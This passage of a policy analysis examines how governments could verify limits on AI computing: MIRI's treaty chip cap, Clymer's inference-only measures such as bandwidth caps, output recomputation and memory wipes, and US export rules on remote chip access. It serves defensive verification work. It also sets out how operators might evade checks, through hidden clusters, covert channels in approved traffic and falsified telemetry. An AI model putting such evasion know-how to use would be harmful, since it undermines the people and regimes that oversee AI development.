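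A lower limit does more damage if it turns out to be unnecessary. MIRI admits that setting the limit too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table", but considers setting it too high much worse. The draft lets the inspectorate change the limits, although either the United States or China could block a permanent change. A limit that proved too low could at least be raised, but nobody could recall a dangerous model once its weights had spread.

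### Three tasks, and the one that fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of enforcing such limits into three tasks:

- Prevent escape: stop monitored sites from breaking the rules.
- Track new chips: make sure every new chip above the threshold goes to a monitored site.
- Find hidden capacity: locate existing chips that their owners have not declared.

They think the first two are achievable because each has a crude fallback. Someone can cut the power to a monitored site if inspectors can't establish what it is doing, and a factory can stop making chips if inspectors can't follow them out. Both would be very expensive, but neither requires a new invention, and both would still work if the compute needed for a violation fell.

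The search for hidden capacity has no such fallback, because nobody can switch off a site they haven't found. As the threshold falls, inspectors have to look for smaller sites, which use less power, employ fewer people and could fit in a larger number of ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect finding hidden sites to become impossible first. According to their analysis, inspectors could find most unconcealed sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents but would do much worse below that size. The cap in the MIRI draft is 16 H100-equivalents, which is 625 times lower.

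Many proposals neglect the task of finding hidden capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten's tables list eight kinds of measures for doing so. Of the four proposals that set limits, those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre contain none of these measures, while the MIRI draft has six.

The first task may be harder than Koopmanschap and Barten suggest. They consider only technical feasibility and leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Cutting the power requires control of the building, and the host state could expel the inspectors. A site with 100,000 H100s could then pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. Reaching a dangerous level might take much longer, but other governments would still need to respond quickly. This is partly why Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated in known places, where a rival could watch them and destroy them in a crisis.

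Scher and colleagues considered going further and dismantling AI chips and the industry that makes them. A state that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people could no longer use existing models, and because they believed monitoring could keep the remaining risk low enough.

### Is a cap of 16 chips too strict?

A cap of 16 H100s can look absurdly low compared with frontier training. At half the usual 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, 16 chips would take about 1,981 years to perform 5×10^26 operations, and a frontier model would probably not fit in their memory. Models of that size have not yet caused a catastrophe, so a critic might conclude that small owners could safely have more chips. If the aim were to keep any unmonitored site about 50 years away from the 2025 frontier, a cap of 64 H100s would be enough, even if algorithms became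 ten times more efficient.

The 1,981-year figure is correct for a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP, but Scher and colleagues designed the draft's cap to keep unmonitored sites from reaching 10^24 FLOP, a limit 500 times lower. They also assume 8-bit training, which doubles the speed. The lower limit and faster training reduce the time to about two years. MIRI thinks a run that long would be unusual enough that somebody might notice it.

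The disagreement is therefore mostly about where to set the ban. MIRI argues that current models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, because AI companies have said they can't rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. It also expects algorithms to keep improving until an agreement takes effect. The case for 64 chips assumes a tenfold gain in efficiency as a conservative allowance for half a century, but at the rate MIRI cites, that gain would take about two years.

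At that rate, algorithmic progress would make up for the fourfold difference between 16 and 64 chips in about 15 months, so the lower cap would gain the coalition only that much time if the research ban failed. If the ban worked, either cap might last a long time. The choice of cap seems less important than whether governments can slow algorithmic progress, which is harder to inspect than a data center.

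The cap is too loose to enforce the draft's own limit on post-training. Scher and colleagues sized it against the ban on large training runs, which has a threshold ten times higher. On their assumptions, 16 unmonitored H100s would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. Post-training usually runs less efficiently, so six months may be more realistic, but a patient owner could still make a forbidden improvement to an open model in that time. The other proposals leave much wider margins. On the same assumptions, the largest site allowed without a licence would need about 32 years to reach the training ban under Aguirre's limits, and over 300 years under those of Miotti and colleagues.

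The draft could close this gap with a lower cap, and Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possibility. But they expect clusters below 100 chips to be difficult to find, and MIRI concedes that even the 16-chip cap "probably isn't reliably monitorable". For clusters that small, the authorities would rely largely on owners reporting themselves, on offers to buy or store their chips, and on undercover operations against illegal dealers. These methods could work well on companies and universities but would do much less against a government hiding its own chips.

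### What it would cost ordinary users

Most people would never own enough hardware to reach the cap, since sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and a few old games consoles have far less computing power. People could also keep using the models that existed when the treaty took effect. They would miss out on the better general-purpose models that companies would otherwise have built, although the inspectorate could make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

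The burden would be heavier for university departments and small companies. A laboratory with three eight-chip servers would have to register them and perhaps move them to another building. To train a model using more than 10^22 FLOP, it would have to let inspectors see all its data, which might include patient records or trade secrets. The draft forbids inspectors from taking data away and requires a log of who has looked at it, but a hospital might still hesitate to open its files to officials from two foreign governments.

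Researchers would face the greatest intrusion. The draft would bar them from publishing, teaching or funding work in banned areas, and it suggests that officials interview people who used to work on restricted topics and monitor their jobs and whereabouts. In the conference version, Scher and colleagues admit that such powers could serve an authoritarian government. They think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely soon.

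Scher and colleagues accept these restrictions on research partly to avoid monitoring ordinary people's home computers. If training kept becoming three times more efficient each year, home computers would eventually be able to produce dangerous models, and a regime that covered every capable chip would have to include them. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and say that trying would be morally undesirable.

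## The case for permitting inference while stopping training

A regime can also regulate computing according to how it is used. Data centres would keep running finished models for customers, while governments halted training or allowed it only under licence. The owner of 100,000 chips could use all of them, provided none trained a model.

*AI 2040*, a scenario by AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to a blogger's account, hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the plan begins with a worldwide pause on new training, probably enforced by checking that data centres do only inference. Training would resume after long negotiations, so the inference-only period would give governments time to reach a more lasting agreement.

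### What people would keep and lose

Most customer spending on AI is for inference. *Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies* (2026), a paper about a different problem, describes inference as the activity that "generates the revenue to fund further training". If training stopped, AI companies would shed a large expense and keep their present income, although investors who had paid for future models would be unhappy.

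A pause on training would also leave the chips intact. *If you can't trust then verify*, an August 2026 post, says that governments could stop the development of advanced AI by seizing or destroying every chip capable of training. It argues instead for treating AI like nuclear power, allowing some uses and preventing others. Governments might agree to that more readily, since they could reverse it if the agreement failed.

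The main drawback is that models would stop improving. Their knowledge would go out of date, and developers could no longer correct faults through further training, as they often do now. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) would therefore allow some post-training, such as training that makes models harder to misuse, provided it did not make them much more capable. Each exception would require inspectors to judge what a training run is for. It would probably be easier to confine licensed training to a few sites and allow only inference at the rest.

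According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, another summary of *AI 2040*, the first verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. If the hardware works, that is cheap compared with switching the chips off.

### Why the proposals focus on communication

Inspectors could try to recognise training from a data centre's power use, as in the experiments described earlier. But a regime that permits inference must also avoid mistaking it for training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) set three detection rules so that each wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary inference, then tried them on five unusual loads that involved no training. Every rule classified all five as training at least 97% of the time. One was an inference service whose demand rose and fell about once a second.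 These results show that a power reading alone might not settle a dispute between two governments, although they don't show how often false alarms would occur in practice, because the researchers chose the loads to be difficult.

Inspectors could also make training impractical on the monitored chips. Training has needed far more communication between chips than inference, which is why *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) calls it "tightly coupled". If inspectors restrict this communication enough, they may be able to stop training without much effect on customers.

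Joshua Clymer examined this idea in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* He assessed whether governments, with a year's preparation, could securely add each of five measures to data centres. He spent about a week on the analysis and wrote it as a private document, so his figures are one author's estimates.

### Removing fast links

The simplest measure is to disconnect the fast cables between server racks. In Clymer's examples, a rack contains chips equal to about 100 H100s, and the fast links carry about 400 gigabytes per second. Ordinary copper connections, which carry about 100 megabytes per second, could replace them. Inspectors could verify partly by looking that the fast network was gone. Clymer thinks governments could implement this within a year.

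Each step of training Llama 3.1 405B produces 810 gigabytes of corrections, which would take about two seconds to send at the original speed and two and a quarter hours over the slower connection. A training run takes many thousands of steps, so the developer would have to change training methods or give up. Some inference also uses the fast links, so operators would need to rearrange their software to keep each copy of a model within one rack.

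This measure needs little new technology. AI Frontiers argues that human inspectors with broad access to AI companies could confirm that particular data centres had been refitted for inference only. They could also question employees and read internal records, which would help them detect whether someone had reconnected a cable after the visit.

### Capping bandwidth

Governments could go further and limit how much data enters or leaves each rack. Simple devices on the cables would verify that traffic stayed below about 100 kilobytes per second in each direction. At that speed, the 810-gigabyte set of corrections would take about 94 days to send. Clymer thinks this limit too is possible within a year.

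Clymer derived the cap from Google's operations. He assumed that Google had chips equal to 3 million H100s in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens of text a month. At 100 H100-equivalents per rack, that makes 30,000 racks. The steps are:

1. 480 trillion tokens a month is about 185 million tokens per second.
2. Divided among 30,000 racks, that is about 6,200 tokens per second for each.
3. At roughly four bytes per token, each rack handles about 25 kilobytes per second.

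Clymer gives "12 billion tokens" per rack per second, which must be a mistake, but his final figure of 20 kilobytes per second is about right. A cap of 100 kilobytes per second would then allow four or five times the average traffic.

The margin may be smaller than it looks, because the calculation spreads Google's tokens over all its chips, including any that were training models or doing other work. If only a quarter of the chips had been serving text, their racks would have averaged about 100 kilobytes per second and used the entire allowance. Demand also varies during the day, so peak traffic would be higher than the average. Clymer designed the cap for text, and models that process or produce video would need a much higher one. A government that wanted to keep all existing services running would have to loosen the cap or grant exceptions.

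### Recomputing outputs

A cap limits how much data leaves a rack but not what the data contains. Inspectors could check the content by repeating a sample of the work:

1. The operator declares which model and software it is running.
2. Devices on the cables record the traffic to and from every server.
3. The inspectors choose some recorded inputs at random and run the declared model on them.
4. They compare the results with the recorded outputs.

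If a recomputed output matches the recorded one, this shows that the output came from the declared model and the recorded input. If every output matched and no traffic escaped recording, copies of the model could communicate only through their ordinary answers. Clymer thinks recomputation is probably feasible within a year, but he is unsure whether inspectors could reduce hidden channels (ways to pass unapproved information through approved traffic) to below 1% of that traffic.

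Part of the difficulty is rounding. A chip rounds the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the final digits. Two runs of the same model may therefore give slightly different outputs even when the operator is honest. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) handles this with a statistical test. The verifier reruns the inputs with the model, numerical precision and random seed fixed, and checks whether the differences are small enough to be harmless noise. This can catch an operator who serves a different model, but it leaves some uncertainty about small differences.

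Recomputation also threatens secrecy, because inspectors normally need a model's weights to rerun it. A reader of Clymer's post called sharing them with an adversary "a tough ask", and the reply agreed that this was a big downside. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes rerunning the model in an environment cut off from other networks, using random samples of records that the operator had already committed to. Its fallback is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a computation was correct without revealing the secret data behind it. Such proofs have been many orders of magnitude slower than the inference they check, although researchers are narrowing the gap.

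### Wiping memory

If recomputation misses something, unapproved data could build up on the servers, but periodic memory wipes would remove it. To wipe a server, the operator fills its memory with random-looking data that takes time to generate, and the inspectors ask for pieces from unpredictable places. A server that answers immediately must have stored the data, so that part of its memory cannot contain anything else. The operator then reloads an approved model through a faster channel.

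Clymer thought the memory wipe might be impractical because it must be almost complete. A rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each has 19,200 gigabytes. A small model of one gigabyte would occupy about 0.005% of that, so inspectors would need to account for more than 99.99% of the memory to rule it out. They might not know about every piece of memory inside a competitor's hardware.

### Accounting for the chips' time or memory

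The remaining measure, which Clymer calls proof of work or proof of memory, compares declared work with the servers' capacity. Inspectors first recompute some outputs to confirm which model is running. They then rerun the declared requests to measure how many chip-hours or how much memory the requests need. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of the servers' computing time or memory, little is left for anything else. Clymer judged this probably practical, but with many snags and not yet robustly demonstrated.

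A chip's time is hard to account for because even a chip that is only running inference spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Inspectors would have to decide whether apparently unused processing capacity was really idle. Memory may be easier to account for, since an operator can fill any spare space with known random data and answer questions about it.

Another reader of Clymer's post suggested checking that the approved weights were present in the chips' memory, because the weights might leave too little room for the intermediate values that training needs. Clymer agreed that this was a valid approach, but he had left it out because he wanted methods that did not require trust in the existing hardware, which he considered the right standard for agreements between rival states.

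### The main objection and three standards

Clymer's main objection is that reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so a small hidden cluster and a large monitored one could complement each other. He therefore thinks existing prototypes would hardly slow training, even though they might make conventional pre-training on the monitored chips very difficult.

The objection also makes the rule harder to draft. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the effects of using more inference depend on whether it serves outside customers or is part of a company's internal training programme. A law that permitted all "inference" would permit both. To exclude the training use, the law would need to specify which models may run and for what purposes, as MIRI's design tries to do with lists of approved models and prohibited uses.

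Clymer proposes three stricter standards. He thinks any one of them would probably make training with current methods impractical:

- Inspectors account for more than 95% of the servers' computation or memory.
- They wipe the servers' memory every few minutes.
- They recompute outputs accurately enough to keep hidden channels below 0.01% of output.

The 95% standard comes from Clymer's assumption that a developer might keep about 5% of its compute in secret data centres. If less than 5% of the monitored capacity is unaccounted for, misusing it would add little to what the developer could already do in secret. The standard therefore depends on the size of the hidden share. The summary of *AI 2040* says that about 99% of relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare. If only 1% were hidden, Clymer's reasoning would raise the standard to 99%.

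The standard for memory wipes depends on the bandwidth cap. A rack that receives 100 kilobytes per second can take in only 30 megabytes in five minutes, a tiny fraction of a large model. If governments raised the cap to allow video, they would need to wipe memory more often or find another safeguard.

The 0.01% standard is a hundred times stricter than the 1% that Clymer attributed to prototypes at the time. With a cap of 100 kilobytes per second, it would let each rack send about ten bytes per second of unapproved output. Clymer chose it because it was far below what any published reinforcement-learning method he had seen could work with.

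After publishing the analysis, Clymer became more optimistic. He added a note saying that governments could probably develop these measures at short notice and that researchers would build prototypes of some within a few months. He thought proof of memory and output recomputation, in particular, would probably work.

### Progress towards the standards

Recomputation has since made the clearest progress. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested whether the differences between honest runs were really random by running several families of language models on rented Nvidia chips. When the chip model, software, numerical format and division of work among chips stayed the same, the outputs were identical to the last bit, except with certain routines for compressed models that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

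Cankaya found that the number of requests a chip handles together can also change the result, so the operator has to record this one extra number for each pass through the model. He also built a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact results of four kinds of Nvidia chip. Inspectors might therefore be able to check a chip's work without owning the same kind of chip.

Exact matching would make the 0.01% standard much easier to test. If one output in 10,000 were false, inspectors who checked 30,000 random outputs would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false output. The operator would have to explain even a single mismatch and could not blame a small discrepancy on rounding, as it could with approximate matching.

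It is less clear how well this would work in a large commercial data centre. Cankaya tested the emulator mainly on separate parts of a model with 4 billion weights, but also checked one complete pass. Major software updates changed some internal values by 1% to 5%, so inspectors would need the exact version of everything. Checking that answers match also leaves other channels open, such as the timing of messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes devices to record a site's traffic, says such channels need separate protection.

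Memory wipes are much further from Clymer's standard. In *Memory Wipes*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design reports tests on a small Raspberry Pi computer and on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. From the measured speeds, the firm estimated that wiping one tray of a newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Wiping the disks too could raise this to more than 24 hours, because a disk slows down sharply after its fast cache fills. In one test, wiping a one-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes.

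Even a 43-minute wipe is too slow to repeat every few minutes. To keep lost time below 5%, an operator could wipe the memory only about once every 14 hours, and less often if the time needed to check the wipe and reload the model is included. Moving disks out of the racks would help, and Amodo Design is considering it. The firm expects to reduce the memory it cannot wipe to less than about one gigabyte, roughly the size of the small model in Clymer's calculation.

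Proof of memory relies on the same kind of challenge as wipes, so work on wipes may help it too. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, mentions a proposal by Mauricio Baker of RAND to use memory challenges as a basis for proving what a data centre is doing. It also describes a prototype by Roy Rinberg of Harvard that deals with variation in recomputed outputs. But many of the approaches discussed at the meeting were not ready for use at scale.

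Two larger tests are under way. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says the firm is building a pilot that combines traffic recording with the DiFR method on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted verification equipment to racks of H100 servers and invited a government-funded team to attack it. The team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes, which makes its results more useful than a demonstration by the equipment's designer.

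Much of the engineering remains to be done. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed, reports that Amodo graded most of the 17 tasks its approach requires as either not started or not on track, and memory wipes as "uncertain". Clymer's forecast of early prototypes looks reasonable, but none of these projects describes a system that meets any of his three standards in a working data centre.

### If training methods change

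All five measures were designed around current training methods. If developers learn to train with much less communication, slow links and bandwidth caps will be less effective. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that some newer methods already spread training over distant sites, which weakens checks designed to detect one large, concentrated run.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised training run so far at about 0.1% of frontier scale. This is somewhat reassuring for now, but developers have had little reason to train without fast networks while they were free to use them, and a ban on those networks would give them a reason.

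Clymer expects that meeting any of his standards would gain at least a year, because developers would need that long to find new methods, if they could find them at all. He thinks that could be enough, since governments might spend a year preparing the measures and another year benefiting from them, and by then more robust security features built into the chips might be ready. But he sees no fundamental reason why new methods would take so long if powerful AI systems were already doing much of the research.

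A more lasting solution would rely on a difference between training and inference that no new algorithm could remove. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* claims to identify one. A finished model can answer each request separately, whereas a frontier training run must combine what it learns from an enormous amount of data. The paper proposes ways for a data centre to prove that its work consists of separate pieces without revealing confidential information. It argues that no data centre could pass this test while doing a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed to defeat it. If that argument is correct, an inference-only regime could last much longer than the year Clymer hopes for.

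## The case for monitoring exported chips and foreign customers

The United States already runs a partial regime through its export controls on AI chips, which treat foreign and American computing differently. A Malaysian data centre may have to show who its customers are before it can buy Nvidia chips, while an American company training its own models in Texas faces no such check. Washington designed the controls to keep China and other rivals from using American chips, and they do not limit what American developers train at home.

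### Control without a treaty

The main attraction of monitoring exported chips and foreign customers is that the United States can do it alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes the export rules, released its newest rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. MIRI's draft treaty would need American and Chinese signatures before inspections could begin. Foreign data centres comply with the export rules because they want to keep buying chips, and American companies design most of the advanced ones.

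Supporters also want to preserve the American lead in AI. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says China's AI relies heavily on American technology and illicit purchases, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. His committee concluded that DeepSeek had developed its model with Nvidia chips banned from export to China. If Aarne and Petrie are right that the developers with the most compute stay ahead, restricting a rival's chip supply should lengthen the lead. A longer lead would not address concerns about what the leading American companies might build.

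### Renting instead of buying

In October 2023, BIS required a licence to export advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" based in China or Macau. It did not specify whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that rented it over the internet. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese firms. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), smugglers probably took some of these chips to China, but renting had the advantage of looking legal.

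WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the seller shipped nothing to the user.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the controls on chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced models that developers keep private. It created a worldwide licence requirement, put 18 countries in a favoured tier, and limited how many chips some customers elsewhere could receive. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

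BIS instead warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies would be a red flag for possible use in weapons or military intelligence (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). For the next eighteen months, Chinese companies therefore faced no explicit limit on how much compute they could rent.

### The rule of November 2026

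The new rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", sets that limit. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes its main provisions. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to or for companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself operates.

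TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 16,000 TPP. It runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about the same whichever peak speed is used. Twelve million TPP is therefore about 750 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives the same figure, taken from TechCrunch. Running at 40% of peak, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's proposed threshold for banning training.

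An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between buildings that work together. The rule counts "linked data centers" as one if they share resources, balance workloads or otherwise operate as a single pool. It also covers foreign-made servers that contain the controlled chips.

Suppliers must find out what checks the data centre makes on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. The rule also covers customers acting on behalf of someone else. For example, if a Singaporean company rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, BIS treats the compute as provided for the Chinese company.

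Chips can come under the rule after they are installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator who starts providing restricted access after buying the chips needs authorisation for the change. Operators who already had such customers when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those who miss the deadline risk losing future supplies.

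"Commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for users, are exempt if the operator files an online report and the chips do nothing else for the restricted customer. Online shops and social media companies use such systems heavily, so the exemption covers a lot of ordinary business.

The rule also requires a licence for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted from there. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report every month (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates has a separate requirement, with an exception for deals among approved companies. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*,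 2026).

The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS says "has never been enforced". The replacement is in force, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could revise it.

### What the threshold leaves out

The 12 million TPP limit applies to one data centre or one linked group. As the law firms describe it, the rule does not require anyone to add up what a Chinese company rents from unrelated operators in several countries. The company could rent well over 750 H100s in total while every supplier complied, and only a government that collected records from all the suppliers would notice.

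A provision in BIS's 2023 rule narrows this gap. BIS now says that the rule already covered any data centre where a restricted company remotely used more than half of the computing power. It therefore applies to a small data centre below the new threshold if the centre works mostly for one Chinese customer, but not if it gives that customer only a third of its chips.

The new threshold is still much stricter than the industry's previous practice. In November 2026, before the rule appeared, Nvidia told data centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. An operator with 100,000 H100s could have met that condition while renting 49,000 of them to Chinese customers, about 65 times as many as the rule now allows without a licence.

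### Objections at home and abroad

Existing law supports export control less firmly than it first appears. It gives BIS power over exports, but WilmerHale doubts that this power clearly covers a foreign company selling computing time. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate such sales. If a court shared WilmerHale's doubt, the part of the rule that covers renting would be at risk of being struck down. Nvidia says it wants Congress to pass a law authorising the new restrictions.

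Companies also object that BIS is applying a new interpretation retroactively. BIS says the words "for an entity" always covered chips that a restricted company used remotely most of the time, and it tells companies that interpreted the 2023 rule more narrowly to report their own violations. That seems unfair to those that relied on the earlier advice about cloud services, although BIS could reply that the advice was about cloud computing in general.

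The industry criticized the Diffusion Rule much more harshly. In FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, Nvidia's Ned Finkle says the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security", and the head of a trade group warns that it could fragment supply chains and discourage the use of American technology. The November rule is narrower. Nvidia faces scrutiny in Congress over chips that may have reached China, and has promised to apply the November rule worldwide.

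Importing countries have reason to resent how the rule treats their companies. A Malaysian cloud firm needs a licence to import advanced chips, while an American competitor nearby is exempt if it files monthly reports. The Commerce Department also says it may impose measures such as import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Some of these governments may still want better records for their own purposes. Shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would also help anyone looking for hidden compute.

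The controls restrict Chinese companies but give China nothing in return, such as a right to inspect American data centres, and they strengthen its reasons for making its own chips. BIS warned in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking US rules, but the United States would probably struggle to track chips that no American company designed or sold. The regime is therefore likely to cover a smaller share of the world's compute as Chinese production grows.

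### How to tell where a chip is

A licence specifies where a chip may go, but somebody has to check that it stays there. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods of checking in the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress: building inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chip.

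The third method can work by timing. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored on the chip and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, that chip cannot be in mainland China.

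An inspector learns much less from a slow reply, because congestion or an indirect route can make a nearby chip seem far away. A missing reply is also ambiguous, since the chip may be broken, switched off or gone. Either result would be a reason to visit the site. The method also fails if someone can copy the key from one machine to another.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions that the company could implement them. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request to confirm his account. His account is plausible because Nvidia was already offering customers a tool for checking where their chips were.

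### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require "neoclouds", firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the software if they are outside the United States. According to am730's *英偉達：擴大國安和出口管制合規計劃 作出三項人事調整*, Nvidia said in the statement that the software lets customers verify the identity and location of its products for BIS audits, and that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a number that is growing.

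An open-source program on each server reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей* lists what it collects:

- how busy the chips are and how fast data moves through their memory;
- power use and temperature;
- the state of the fast links between chips;
- memory errors and other signs of failing hardware.

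Operators can use these readings to find idle or faulty equipment, and Nvidia offered the service for that purpose before making it a condition for foreign neoclouds. The software also checks cryptographically that a chip is running approved firmware, the basic code that controls it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that this check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

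The coverage is still small. Even if each of the 100,000 GPUs had the computing power of three H100s, together they would have only a tenth of what Clymer assumed for Google alone. The figure also includes the GPUs of customers who installed the software voluntarily, so it does not show how many of the chips are in places that worry BIS.

Nvidia has not explained exactly how the software will establish a chip's location during an audit. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) adds that nobody yet knows when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalties. Refusing to sell more chips would be the obvious penalty, but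 it would cost Nvidia revenue, which is a weakness of leaving enforcement to the seller.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal duty rather than a company's policy. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the text changed little in these negotiations. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it had passed one every year for half a century.

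The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent to or moved within a foreign country. If the final law keeps that deadline, the requirement might not begin until late 2027. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, and the wording suggests that it would not cover chips already abroad until someone moved or resold them.

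The department could choose among several kinds of mechanism, of which periodic inspection is a weak one. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out that the bill mentions "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman worries that an owner who knew the date could rearrange the site before inspectors arrived. The department could fix this in its own regulations by requiring surprise visits or location signals between inspections.

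### From the customer's name to the training run

If these measures work, BIS could learn with reasonable confidence where a foreign operator keeps its newer chips. Learning who uses them is harder, because the evidence is mainly contracts and ownership records supplied by an operator that earns money from the customer. A company with hidden Chinese owners might pass an honest but superficial check.

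The United States has been willing to rely on such checks even inside China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 there. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the Chinese importer must screen its customers and keep banned users, such as those on US blacklists, from accessing the chips remotely. It would be very difficult for American officials to confirm this from outside. Nvidia has since stopped the sales, so there has been little chance to see whether the arrangement works.

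A chip's location and its customer's name do not show what anyone trained on it. This matters even for enforcing the November rule, because two of its provisions depend on what the chips are used for. The recommender exemption applies only if the chips run nothing but recommender systems for the customer. Recommender systems also need training, so detecting training from power readings would not show whether the operator qualified for the exemption. Billing records would not settle whether the provision on indirect customers applies, because a Singaporean firm's bill would be the same whether it trained a model for itself or for a company in Shanghai.

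Fleet Intelligence might eventually help with this. It collects some of the same readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to distinguish training from other work, so Nvidia may already receive enough data to guess roughly what a chip is doing. But approved firmware on the chip would not stop a cloud company from falsifying the readings on its own servers. Nvidia's announcement covers the identity and location of chips but does not require anyone to check what they compute.

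At best, BIS could establish that a foreign site was not giving Chinese companies more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power, but not whether a permitted customer had trained a dangerous model there. It would know even less about an American developer's own data centres, which these rules do not require anyone to inspect.

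## Can inspectors tell what a declared data centre has done?

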